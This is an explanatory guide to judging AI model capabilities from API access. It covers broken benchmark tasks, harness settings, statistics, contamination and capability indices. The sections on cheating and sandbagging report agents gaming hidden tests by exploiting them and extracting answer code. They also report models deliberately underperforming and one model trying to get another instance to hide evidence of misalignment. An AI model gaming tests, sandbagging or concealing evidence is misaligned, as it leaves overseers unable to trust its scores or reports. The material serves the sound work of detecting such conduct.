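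About 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark, were flawed. If no legitimate solution could pass them, the highest achievable score was about 84%, close to the best score at the time, 80.9%. Interpreting that score as failure on one in five real programming tasks would then have badly underrated the model. OpenAI also found that some of the tasks had been in models' training data, which can raise scores.

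OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, then withdrew that advice in July 2026. Its paper *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks. An automated filter flagged 286 of them. A review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final judgment, classed 200 as broken (27.4% of the public tasks). A separate review by five engineers per task found 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

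By that estimate, a model that passed every sound task and failed every broken one would score about 70%. The best model scored 80.3%, so it must have passed at least a third of the broken tasks. Some of these have weak tests that accept incomplete solutions, and a model might also guess an unstated requirement or remember the original fix. The only reliable way to correct an old score is to remove the broken tasks and score the rest again. Dividing the old score by 0.7 would wrongly assume that the model failed every broken task.

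Both audits probably undercount the flaws. The first examined only tasks that a model often failed, so it would have missed most tasks with overly lenient tests. The second closely examined only the tasks that the filter had flagged. Engineers named lenient tests as the main fault in flagged tasks that make up 9.4% of the whole benchmark, more than twice the share that the agents found.

Mathematics benchmarks also contain errors. In May 2026 Epoch announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of FrontierMath's problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that a new version, released a month later, addressed errors in 42% of the problems. This matches the breakdown from systems-analysis.ru, which says that Epoch corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed 12.

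backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which reposts Epoch's announcements, reports that the correction raised scores across the board but left the rankings broadly similar. Such errors matter less in a relative capability assessment, because both models face the same faulty problems. But if an assessment uses a fixed trigger, such as a score of 60%, a corrected answer key could push a model past it without any change in the model.

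The Model X team can run a small audit of its own. It should read every pilot question that both of its strongest models got wrong, because a wrong answer key is a likely explanation. It should also read a random sample of the questions they got right, to catch lenient grading. A language model can do the first review, as OpenAI's agents did, but a person who knows the subject should make the final decision.

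### Fixing the settings

The team next writes a protocol that fixes the exact prompt, harness, tools, reasoning effort, token budget, number of attempts and scoring rule for every model.

Changing reasoning effort alone can more than triple a model's score. On ARC Prize's basic harness, Astra scored 17.5% at low effort, 38.6% at medium, 54.8% at high, 59.3% at xhigh and 62.7% at max. Higher effort usually helps, but ARC Prize's run with effort set to none, which is outside the five levels OpenAI documents for customers, scored 35.2%, twice the result at low effort. Higher effort also didn't always cost more. The max run was the cheapest of the six, at barely half the price of the medium run ($48,090), perhaps because a model that understands a game early needs fewer moves.

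A token budget limits how much the model can write, including its reasoning. If the limit is too low, the model reaches it before answering and scores zero on that question. If this happens on five of sixty pilot questions, the limit could be lowering the model's score by up to about eight percentage points. The team should raise the limit until cut-offs are rare, then use the same limit for the reference model unless that model needs more.

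The token budget also affects the cost of a run. At Astra's rate of $50 per million output tokens, a run of 400 questions that average 20,000 output tokens costs $400. Agent tasks can cost far more, since one task may involve hundreds of requests.

The number of attempts changes what the score means. Some evaluators report pass@k, which counts a task as solved if at least one of k attempts succeeds. If a model has probability p of solving a task on each independent attempt, then

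pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Pass@k counts a task as solved if any of k attempts succeeds, so a task that a model solves half the time on one attempt counts as solved 97% of the time with five. Pass@k is a sensible measure if a user can easily check answers and try again. The average over single attempts suits most other purposes. An evaluator who compares one model's pass@5 with another's pass@1 learns almost nothing about which model is better.

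NAAIMES usefully distinguishes scoring from generation. Evaluators should use the same rubric and grader for every model, because otherwise they may be measuring a difference between graders. They have more freedom with prompts and settings. A prompt that works badly for one model gives little idea of what that model could do, so evaluators who want to know its best performance may need to tailor the prompt. They then have to put about the same work into each model and record what they tried.

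### Two harnesses, two scores

In September 2026 ARC Prize published scores of 62.7% and 99.9% for Astra on the same day. The scores came from the same games but different harnesses.

An ARC-AGI-3 game can take hundreds of moves. With ARC Prize's Standard harness, the model carries forward only the thinking it writes in its notes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's private reasoning between requests, in a form that ARC Prize cannot read, and summarises the conversation when it grows too long (compaction). At max effort, Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 98.6% with the Provider Adapter harness, so the harness made a difference of 36 points. At high effort, Astra scored 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness.

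OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported the same effect in July, with GPT-5.6 Sol on the public games. The official harness at that time discarded the model's reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time from a record of its moves and some brief notes. Once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced truncation with compaction. Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model used about a sixth of the output tokens. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48% on these games. (The scoring system compares a player's number of moves with a human baseline, so 48% does not mean that people failed half the games.)

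People soon mixed up the two harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* discusses a widely repeated comparison of Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, a mistake TNW also made in its launch coverage. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%. The improvement on that harness was still large, at 54.9 points, but the comparison overstated it by 37 points.

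ARC Prize defends the Standard harness as a minimal interface that gives every developer's model the same conditions. OpenAI argues that evaluators should use the same settings as its own products. OpenAI has an interest in settings that raise its scores, but ARC Prize's later runs with Astra support OpenAI's factual claim.

OpenAI has the better argument for a safety baseline, because the evaluator wants to know what a competent user could get out of the model, and that user would turn these features on. The comparison with the reference model is fair only if that model also gets the features its developer recommends. The Model X team should run each model in its recommended configuration for the main result, then repeat a subset of tasks with both models on the same plain harness. If Model X scores higher than the reference model in one setup and lower in the other, the team should report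 both results and not claim that either model is stronger.

ARC Prize also tested Astra in a harness called PRO-LONG, where it could write and run code. For a maze game with guards, Astra wrote a maze solver and later added modules for handling combat and moving patrols. ARC Prize cautions that such results reflect the model and its tools together, and that the people in its human trials had no code interpreter.

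### From pilot to full run

NAAIMES recommends dividing a benchmark into three non-overlapping sets before the full run: two to five questions to try by hand, 70–80% for tuning prompts and settings, and 20–30% for the final result. Tuning prompts on the same questions used for the final score tends to overstate the model's ability. NAAIMES calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in capability elicitation.

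The percentages are only a starting point, and applying them here would make the result less precise. If the team had 400 questions and kept only a quarter for the final result, the standard error would be double what it would be with all 400. NAAIMES says that the absolute size of each set matters more than its share of the total. Sixty tuning questions would probably be enough for a multiple-choice or short-answer benchmark, which leaves the rest for measurement.

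The pilot should first reproduce a published score for one of the reference models. The Center for AI Safety did this for *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, matching its setup against OpenAI's reported results for GPT-5.4. Its first large runs had revealed bugs in the evaluation framework, which it fixed. It also documented its hardware, because hardware can affect coding results. If the Model X team gets 40% where a developer reported 60%, it should suspect its own harness before the developer's score.

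The team then reads transcripts, starting with the failures, which it sorts into wrong answers, refusals, answers cut off by the token limit, formatting errors, broken tools and grading mistakes. Only the wrong answers are good evidence of a limit in the model's ability. The team can fix most of the other failures and run the pilot again, recording each change and its effect. When there are too many transcripts to read, software can search for refusal phrases, or another model can look for particular faults. A person should check a sample of the resulting labels.

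Many questions in Humanity's Last Exam have short answers that a model could write in several equivalent forms, such as 1/2 and 0.5, so exact matching would reject some correct answers. A language model handles these variations better as a grader, but it also makes mistakes. A team that uses one should grade perhaps a hundred answers by hand, including some from each model tested, and check whether the grader's mistakes favor one model.

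For the full run, the team freezes the protocol and sends each question to Model X and the reference model at about the same time, so that both models' results come from the same period if the API slows down or changes. The team retries requests that fail because of a network or server error, but never wrong answers. It should decide in advance how to treat refusals. The clearest approach is to count them as failures in the main score and report their number next to it.

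NAAIMES recommends that evaluators keep the full inputs and outputs, including the grader's, along with the model version, the provider, all settings and the exact version of the code. Evaluators should label each log as a debugging, tuning or final run. Otherwise, someone who returns to the files months later may average a faulty pilot run into the result.

### Error bars

Even a well-run benchmark gives only an estimate. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats its questions as a random sample from a much larger pool that someone could have written. The average score on the sample estimates the average over the pool. Its standard error is

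SE = √(Var(s) / n)

where n is the number of questions and Var(s) is the variance of the scores across questions. If every answer is simply right or wrong, and p is the fraction right, this becomes

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score. It accounts for chance variation in the choice of questions and in the model's answers, but not for errors caused by faulty tasks or a poor harness, which can be much larger.

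The formula assumes independent questions. Many benchmarks break this assumption by asking several questions about one passage or translating one question into many languages. Miller's remedy is to add a term for questions in the same group:

SE_clustered = √(SE² + (1/n²) Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄))

The sum covers every ordered pair of different questions i and j within the same group, and s̄ is the average score. If a model tends to get whole groups right or wrong, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found that the clustered standard error was three times the simple one. The levels of one ARC-AGI-3 game also form a group, so 25 games with several levels each may provide little more information than 25 independent observations.

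NIST has used a more elaborate method, generalised linear mixed models, which explicitly model the differences between questions. It applied the method to 22 language models on three benchmarks and found that it often measures uncertainty more precisely than the usual methods. A small team can start with Miller's formulas, which need only a spreadsheet.

### Model X against a reference model

Suppose Model X answers 58% of 400 questions correctly and the reference model answers 54% of the same questions correctly. The standard errors are √(0.58 × 0.42 / 400) and √(0.54 × 0.46 / 400), both about 2.5 points. If the team treats the two scores as unrelated, the standard error of the difference is

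SE_unpaired = √(SE_A² + SE_B²)

or about 3.5 points. The 95% interval for Model X's lead then runs from about −2.9 to 10.9 points.

The scores are related, however, because both models tend to find the same questions hard. A paired comparison uses this fact:

SE_paired = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r × SE_A × SE_B)

Here r is the correlation between the models' scores across questions. If r is 0.6, the standard error falls to about 2.2 points and the interval runs from about −0.3 to 8.3. The team gets this extra precision without asking new questions, but it needs both models' results for each question, not just their published averages.

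With these figures, both models get about 184 questions right, and both get about 136 wrong. Model X alone gets about 48 right, and the reference model alone gets about 32. Only these last 80 questions help show which model is better. Tossing a fair coin 80 times would produce a split at least as uneven as 48 to 32, in either direction, about one time in eleven.

The models may differ even though the interval includes zero. Model X could be slightly weaker than the reference model or up to eight points stronger. If the developer released the reference model without special safeguards, the team cannot use this result to clear Model X, because it could still have a substantial lead. If the reference model did need safeguards, the lower end of the interval matters more, because it suggests that Model X is at worst about as strong on these questions. That is a good reason to investigate further.

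About 840 questions would narrow the interval to plus or minus 3 points. If the observed lead stayed at 4 points, the interval would then run from 1 to 7 and exclude zero. But the lead might shrink as the sample grows, so the team should plan for the smallest true difference it wants to detect. Miller's formula for this is

n = (z_α/2 + z_β)² × V / δ²

where δ is that difference and V is the variance of the difference between the models' scores on a single question. The two z values set the risks of a false alarm and of a miss. For a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detection, they are 1.96 and 0.84. In this example V is about 0.197, so the team needs about 965 questions to detect a true lead of 4 points and about 1,720 for 3 points. With only 400, it could reliably detect a lead of about 6 points.

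Miller suggests that new benchmarks have at least 1,000 questions, based on an example in which he calculates that detecting a 3-point difference requires 969. He made an arithmetic slip, and the formula gives about 727 with the variances and the correlation of 0.5 that he assumes. His advice is still reasonable, since the Model X example requires even more questions.

The team could also ask each question several times. Suppose a model's chance of answering a question correctly is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Asking every question twice would then reduce the variance of the model's score by a third, and asking four times would halve it. No number of repeats could reduce it by more than two-thirds, because the rest comes from which questions the benchmark contains. Doubling the number of questions halves the variance and requires only as many answers as asking each original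 question twice. The team should therefore add new questions first and use repeats only when it has no more to add. It should also average the repeats for each question before calculating the standard error, because repeated answers to the same question are not independent.

Humanity's Last Exam has about 2,500 questions, roughly half of them in mathematics and physics, so it could supply another 440. Running both models on these would cost about $880 at Astra's output price, assuming 20,000 tokens per answer.

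## Scores that mislead

Error bars account for chance, but a score can also be wrong for reasons that more questions won't fix. In the last example, Model X led the reference model by 4 points on 400 questions, or 16 answers. Memorisation would explain the whole lead if Model X had memorised 16 answers that it could not have worked out. If a safety filter had instead blocked 16 questions that Model X could have answered, its real lead would be 8 points.

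### Contamination

Developers train models on internet text, which can include benchmark questions and their answers. This contamination raises scores because a model can recall an answer instead of working it out. Developers can delete copies of the questions before training, but *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) argues that this isn't enough. Paraphrases, fragments of solutions, online discussions and synthetic data can still help the model produce the right answer.

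*On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) measured how much deliberate contamination raises a model's scores. One copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, was trained on 15,000 clean examples, and another on 10,000 clean examples plus three repetitions of six benchmarks. The clean copy averaged 42.5% on those benchmarks, and the contaminated copy averaged 53.3%. A copy trained on 1.2 million clean examples scored 61.2%, so a high score alone is not a sign of contamination.

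*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) has more direct evidence from four base models, which have not yet been trained to act as assistants. The researchers gave each model some solved examples and a test question, then let it keep writing after its answer. Some models went on to write other questions and answers from the same test that were not in the prompt. One reproduced a typo from the original. The researchers counted an item as leaked only if the model reproduced the full question, any answer options and the reference answer. By that rule, Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base leaked 96.3% of HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, and 80.1% of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base leaked 9.1% and 0.8%.

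The researchers then rescored the models with every leaked item marked wrong. ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2% to 68.6%, which moved it from first to last among the four models. This correction is too harsh, because ERNIE could probably have solved many of the leaked problems anyway. On GSM8K, its score fell from 91.2% to 17.2%. Only 19.9% of the questions were unleaked, so ERNIE got about 86% of those right, compared with about 92% of the leaked ones. If the two groups are equally hard, memorisation added about 5 points to the overall score, far less than the 74 points that rescoring removed. The true figure could be higher, since ERNIE may have memorised questions that the probe missed.

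A customer cannot run this probe on a finished assistant, but can compare a model's scores on original and altered tasks. MaxxBench, a benchmark by Lo and Lo (2026), makes small changes, such as requiring lowercase filenames, to 89 tasks from the coding benchmark DeepSWE. In *Benchleaking*'s tests, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 83.8% on the original tasks and 68.0% on the altered ones, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5%.

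Some of that drop may have come from the altered tasks being harder. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, found that even the models they used as clean references scored about 21 points lower on reworded questions from HellaSwag, a test of common sense. They therefore subtract a clean model's drop from the drop of the model under test. No model is known to be clean for MaxxBench, but the two models' drops there differ by only 2.5 points. Whatever lowered the scores affected both models about equally, and Kimi stayed ahead.

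Xiao and Cheng compared 47 public models on original and reworded questions from four benchmarks. The two rankings were almost identical (rank correlation 0.997), and no model moved more than three places. The method can catch serious contamination, because one model deliberately trained on GSM8K's test questions fell 17 places on that benchmark. The stable rankings are reassuring for a relative capability assessment, which depends on comparisons between models. However, the models come from the era of Llama 2 and Qwen1.5, and the gap between ERNIE and DeepSeek suggests that contamination can now vary much more from model to model.

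An agent may also reveal contamination by what it writes. One task in Terminal-Bench 4.0, a benchmark of command-line work, asks for a four-part harmony in the style of Bach and gives no vocal ranges. *Benchleaking* reports that when Kimi K3.1 Pro was asked to list its instructions, it included all four ranges that the hidden tests check. While solving tasks normally, it stated what appeared to be hidden rules on 9 of 63 tasks, and its predecessor did so on 1. A model that knows music theory might guess a conventional vocal range. Guessing is a poorer explanation for an earlier finding by Schaeffer and Räuker (2026), who edited a task to contradict a hidden rule and found that the model still followed the old rule.

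Evaluators can do some of this work through an API. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) describes an audit using only public APIs and open benchmarks. The six models it tested, now old, scored an average of 7.0 points lower on 100 general-knowledge questions when the questions were reworded to refer to things indirectly. In law and ethics, the average drop was 19.8 points. Evaluators can also remove part of a test item and ask the model to fill it in. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 guessed the missing part much less often on newly generated problems than on existing benchmarks.

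The Model X team could reword its questions and give both versions to both models. Suppose rewording lowers Model X's score from 58% to 49% and the reference model's from 54% to 51%. The reference model's 3-point drop roughly estimates the added difficulty, which leaves 6 points of Model X's drop that might come from contamination. If rewording changes the result on a fifth of the questions for each model, the standard error of this 6-point difference is about 6 points with 100 questions and 3 points with 400. The team would need to reword the whole set to learn much, and even then the result would be borderline.

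New questions are better evidence than reworded ones, particularly if the team writes them after Model X's release and keeps them private. They can also detect training on paraphrases, which the rewording test misses. But testing through an API sends the questions to the developer's servers, so a team that wants to reuse them should look for an agreement that the provider won't retain the data.

### Cheating on agentic tasks

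An agent with a command line can sometimes get a high score without doing the task. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, says a model is cheating when it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. Cheating that goes unnoticed raises the score. If the evaluator catches it and marks the run as a failure, the score may be too low, because the model might have solved the task without cheating.

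METR's attempt to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon in June 2026 shows how much this can matter. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) defines this horizon as the time humans typically take to complete tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. OpenAI's o3, for example, had a horizon of about 110 minutes.

To calculate a horizon, METR first needs to know how long each task takes a person. It pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks, which are mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. It runs the model six times on each task and fits a logistic curve to the results. The curve can be written as

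P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

where t is the task's length in human time, h is the 50% horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the probability is one half. With a horizon of 10 hours and a β of 1, a model would have an 80% chance on a task of two and a half hours and a 20% chance on a task of 40 hours.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon measures how difficult a task is, though people often misread it as the time a model can work without help. A two-hour task is one that a new hire or freelancer with little knowledge of the project could finish in two hours. Success rates also vary among tasks near a model's horizon, so the model doesn't have an even chance on each one. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes, and on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours it always succeeded at about a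 third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Measuring Sol required long tasks, which are scarce. METR (2026) had enlarged its suite from 170 to 228 tasks in January, but only five take a person 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. METR considers any time horizon above 16 hours unreliable on this suite.

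METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating by Sol than by any public model it had tested on the same kind of harness. On one task, Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests. On another task, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

METR's standard method counts cheating as failure, which gave GPT-5.6 a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval from 5 to 40. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* puts that roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6. When METR counted the same runs as successes, the estimate rose above 270 hours, but that treats finding a loophole as equivalent to doing the work. Discarding the runs gave an estimate of 71 hours but left no data for several of the most informative long tasks. The interval for that estimate ran from 13 to 11,400 hours, and its upper end is more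 than five years of full-time work.

METR does not consider any of the three numbers robust. It still concluded that Sol was not far beyond the best existing models in software and research, based on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI shared. That conclusion is reasonable, but it rests partly on evidence from the company whose model was being tested. OpenAI also had to approve the post before publication, although METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

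Models differ in how often they cheat, so cheating can distort comparisons as well as individual scores. Gray Swan, a testing startup, measured a cheating rate of 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra across 25 scenarios, 4.1% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports rates of 11% for Opus 5.5 and 75% for Gemini on CheatBench, from the Center for AI Safety. The rates depend on the scenarios, so evaluators should not use either set of rates to correct scores on another benchmark.

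An evaluator with only API access can still see most of what an agent does, because the agent's commands run in the evaluator's own harness. The Model X team should keep the tests and reference solutions where the agent can't reach them, limit its web access so that it can't look up the answers, and tell it plainly what it may not do. Mantas Mazeika, who worked on CheatBench, told IT Brew that an instruction such as "Do your own work" sometimes helps.

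The team should then read successful runs as carefully as failed ones. METR uses language models and keyword searches to flag suspicious runs, and several people review the flagged runs. The team should look more closely at any success that took far fewer steps than usual, and at any run in which the agent opened files unrelated to the task. The team can then calculate the score in the three ways METR used for Sol. If Model X ranks above the reference model every time, the team can be fairly confident in the ranking. If the order changes, the team should report that cheating prevented a clear comparison.

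A high score on tasks that software can check may overstate a model's ability in work that only people can judge. In November 2026 METR released a new version of its time-horizon measurements with much longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models remained weaker at tasks requiring judgment than at coding. For example, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful.

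### Refusals and cut-off answers

Most other faults make a model look weaker than it is. Refusals, for example, usually count as failures, but an evaluator can work out how much they might have lowered a score.

Suppose Model X gets 110 of 200 biology questions right, gets 60 wrong and refuses 30. Its score is 55%. If it had answered all 30 refused questions correctly, it would have scored 70%. Leaving out the refused questions gives 65%, but this assumes they are as hard as the others, and a filter may well block the most advanced ones. The team should report 55% as the score and 55–70% as the range Model X could have scored if it had answered every question. If the reference model scored 60% without refusing anything, the team could not tell which model knows more biology.

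Some refusals are harder to find because the model gives a vague answer or leaves out the important step. If the Model X team can't see the raw chain of thought, it can look for these refusals by adding easy questions on the same topics. A model that solves graduate-level chemistry problems should know what an enzyme does, so if it doesn't answer that question, its safeguards are almost certainly the reason. Disguising questions to get them past the filter would change the test and might break the terms of service.

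Scores are especially misleading when a token limit cuts answers off. Harder questions usually need more reasoning, so a tight limit removes the answers that would distinguish a strong model from an average one. The API's stop code shows which answers were cut off, so they can be rerun.

Agents have a similar problem when they run out of tokens or attempts before finishing a task. flyingpenguin's *LLM Falling Down, Falling Down*, a blog post critical of METR, describes a June 2026 study by the UK AI Security Institute in which scores in software, mathematics, medicine and cybersecurity changed with the number of tokens and attempts. This second-hand account doesn't give the size of the effect, but the Model X team could measure it directly by running the same fifty tasks with three budgets, each twice the last. If the score goes from 40% to 48% to 55%, it is probably still rising, and someone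 with more money could get better results from the model. If it goes from 54% to 55% and stays there, a larger budget is unlikely to help much.

### Weak tools and prompts

A model can also fail because the evaluator gave it a poor prompt or awkward tools. This is called under-elicitation, and it nearly always lowers the score. Signs of it include an agent calling a tool in the wrong format, losing track of earlier work, or stopping to ask a question that nobody will answer.

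METR's *Resources*, an early set of guidelines and software for evaluators, recommends that evaluators correct failures a developer or user could easily fix, then measure again. For example, if an agent writes a correct program but saves it in the wrong folder, a better instruction would fix the problem, so the failure is weak evidence about the model's programming ability. An agent that can't devise the algorithm has a more serious limitation. METR acknowledges that evaluators can overestimate a model by excusing too many failures, or underestimate it by overlooking a fixable weakness.

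OpenAI nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3 in July 2026 by changing the harness, which shows how much elicitation can affect a score.

In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson and colleagues (2023) reviewed techniques for improving a trained model's performance, including better prompts, tools and ways of choosing among several answers. For each technique, they estimated how much more computing power a developer would have needed in training to get the same improvement. Most of the techniques matched the effect of increasing training compute more than fivefold, and some more than twentyfold. These figures are only a rough guide to the gains available today, because the researchers relied on published results from older models and ran no experiments. Still, an evaluator who skips elicitation could easily mistake a strong model for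 one from an earlier generation.

METR estimates that a small, experienced team could complete its recommended elicitation within a month. The Model X team can start with the developer's recommended settings and an established agent harness, then test changes on its tuning questions. With sixty questions, the standard error of a score is about 6 points, so the team will detect only large gains. It should fix obvious faults even when the effect on the score is too small to measure. The team cannot prove it has found the best setup, so the final score remains a lower bound on the model's capability.

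### Sandbagging and evaluation awareness

Sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, also makes a score too low. A related concern is evaluation awareness, when a model recognises that it is probably being tested. The model can still try its best, so awareness alone does not prove that a score is wrong.

There is little evidence on how often models sandbag (deliberately underperform), partly because evaluators would need another way to find out what a model can do. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes an automated review of GPT-5's reasoning that helped METR conclude that sandbagging was unlikely. The review also exposed many cases of cheating. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) is more cautious about newer systems and warns that capable models may hold back on evaluations.

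METR observed that Sol showed substantial situational awareness and reasoned about the evaluation environment. OpenAI had also told METR that the model had tried to get another instance to conceal evidence of misalignment. Both findings make it harder to assume that a model behaves the same way in a test as it does elsewhere. Neither shows that Sol underperformed on METR's tasks, and its frequent cheating suggests that it was trying to get a high score on many of them.

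Outsiders cannot reliably detect sandbagging. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), a red team trained models to underperform and a blue team tried to identify them. Black-box methods could miss these models, because a model can underperform without showing it in its answers or visible reasoning. Probes, which detect patterns in a model's internal activity, did relatively well, but the red team caused false alarms. The blue team's most effective method was fine-tuning, since a model whose score rises sharply after a little training may have been underperforming. But some honest models improved by similar amounts, so even fine-tuning could not always distinguish the two.

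People had deliberately trained these models to underperform, so the experiment doesn't show how common sandbagging is in commercial products. It does show that an evaluator who finds no sign of sandbagging through an API has only weak evidence that none took place.

The Model X team can still look for inconsistent results. The Frontier Model Forum recommends repeating runs with varied prompts and comparing different kinds of assessment. If Model X solves hard problems but fails easy ones in the same field, or does much worse when the prompt mentions a safety test, the team has reason to be suspicious. It should first rule out refusals, cut-off answers and broken tools, which can produce similar patterns and are easier to confirm. If it finds no ordinary explanation, the team should report the discrepancy and not treat the low score as evidence that the model is safe.

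### A checklist for API-only evaluators

The team can work through the table before it accepts a score.

| With API access alone | Fault | Effect on the score | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can detect | Explicit refusals and blocked requests | Too low | Count them and report the range they allow |
| Can detect | Answers cut off by a limit | Too low | Check the stop codes, raise the limit and rerun |
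| Can detect | Tool and formatting errors | Too low | Read the failed runs, fix the harness and rerun |
| Can detect | Cheating that appears in the harness's logs | Too high | Review successful runs and calculate the score in three ways |
| Can only suspect | Contamination | Too high | Compare both models on reworded and new questions |
| Can only suspect | Vague or evasive answers | Too low | Add easy questions on the same topics |
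| Can only suspect | Weak prompts, tools or budgets | Too low | See whether the score is still rising as they improve |
| Can only suspect | Sandbagging that produces inconsistent results | Too low | Vary the prompts and compare easy questions with hard ones |
| Cannot see | Sandbagging that leaves no sign in the outputs | Too low | Ask the developer for deeper access and do not use the score to rule out an ability |
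| Cannot see | Abilities that only fine-tuning would bring out | Too low | Treat the score as a lower bound |
| Cannot see | The training data itself | Too high if it contains test items | Base important conclusions on new, private questions |

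## Turning many scores into a capability level

The Model X team now has scores on six benchmarks and must combine them into an overall level. A plain average works only when every model has taken the same tests. Suppose one model scores 85% on school mathematics and 80% on general knowledge, while another scores 45% on research mathematics and 35% on long agent tasks. The first model averages 82.5% and the second 40%, yet the second is almost certainly stronger.

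Published results are full of gaps that cause this problem. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) collected 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the 6,802 scores in a complete table. The gaps are also systematic. Benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, according to Epoch AI, and evaluators have little reason to run a saturated benchmark on a new model or a very hard one on an old model.

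Averages can be misleading even when the table is complete, because the benchmarks with the most widely spread scores largely determine the ranking, whether or not they measure anything important. A benchmark on which every recent model scores between 96% and 99% adds almost the same amount to every average, so it affects the ranking much less than one with scores from 10% to 70%.

### Capability and difficulty on one scale

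Ho and colleagues solve this by estimating a capability for every model and a difficulty for every benchmark at the same time. Their method is the basis of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a capability index that Epoch AI updates as new models come out. It resembles item response theory, which statisticians use to compare people who have answered different exam questions. The expected score of a model on a benchmark is

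expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is the benchmark's slope. If C equals D, the expected score is 50%. The slope sets how quickly scores rise as models improve. If all the questions on a benchmark are about equally hard, the slope is steep, because weaker models fail nearly all of them and stronger models pass nearly all. *A benchmark is a sensor* describes the trade-off this creates for someone writing a fixed number of questions. Similar questions separate models well within a narrow range, while varied ones cover a wide range with more noise at each level.

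To fit the equation, a computer starts with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, then adjusts them to make the squared differences between expected and actual scores as small as possible, with a mild penalty on extreme values. Ho and colleagues used this method to estimate 253 numbers from 1,324 scores in a few seconds. They left out models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks because these would have too few connections to the rest of the table.

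Those connections let the method compare models that have no benchmark in common. Suppose evaluators ran model A on benchmarks 1 and 2, and model B on benchmarks 2 and 3. The scores on benchmark 2 show which model is stronger, and that helps show whether benchmark 3 is harder than benchmark 1.

The scale is arbitrary. Only the difference between C and D affects the expected score, so adding 10 to every capability and difficulty leaves the score unchanged. Doubling them all and halving every slope also leaves it unchanged. Ho and colleagues fix the scale by giving WinoGrande, an old test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. For the public index, Epoch AI instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. An index value therefore works like a temperature in Celsius. A model at 150 is not 50% more capable than one at 100, but a ten-point gap should in theory represent the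 same improvement anywhere on the scale.

### An example with three benchmarks

An evaluator who already knows a benchmark's slope and difficulty can rearrange the equation to find the capability that a score s implies:

C = D + (1/a) × ln(s / (1 − s))

Suppose three benchmarks have a slope of 1 and difficulties of 0, 1 and 2. Model X scores 73%, 50% and 27%. The first score gives a capability C of 0 + ln(0.73/0.27), or about 1. The second gives 1 + 0, and the third gives about 2 − 1, so C is about 1 on all three benchmarks.

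If the third score were 62% instead, that benchmark alone would imply a capability of about 2.5, while the other two would still imply 1. The least-squares fit to all three would be C = 1.65. A model with that capability should score 84%, 66% and 41%, which is quite different from Model X's results. A model that did get those scores would have the same index value as Model X.

Adding more benchmarks makes the index more stable but also hides an unusual result more thoroughly. If the team had seven benchmarks at each of the three difficulties and only one of the 21 showed the jump, C would rise only from 1 to 1.07. The jump might come from contamination, cheating or a real specialist ability, but someone who saw only the index wouldn't know to investigate.

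### How precise the estimate is

If the slope and difficulty are known, the standard error of a capability estimate from one benchmark with n independent questions is about

SE_C = 1 / (a√(n × s(1 − s)))

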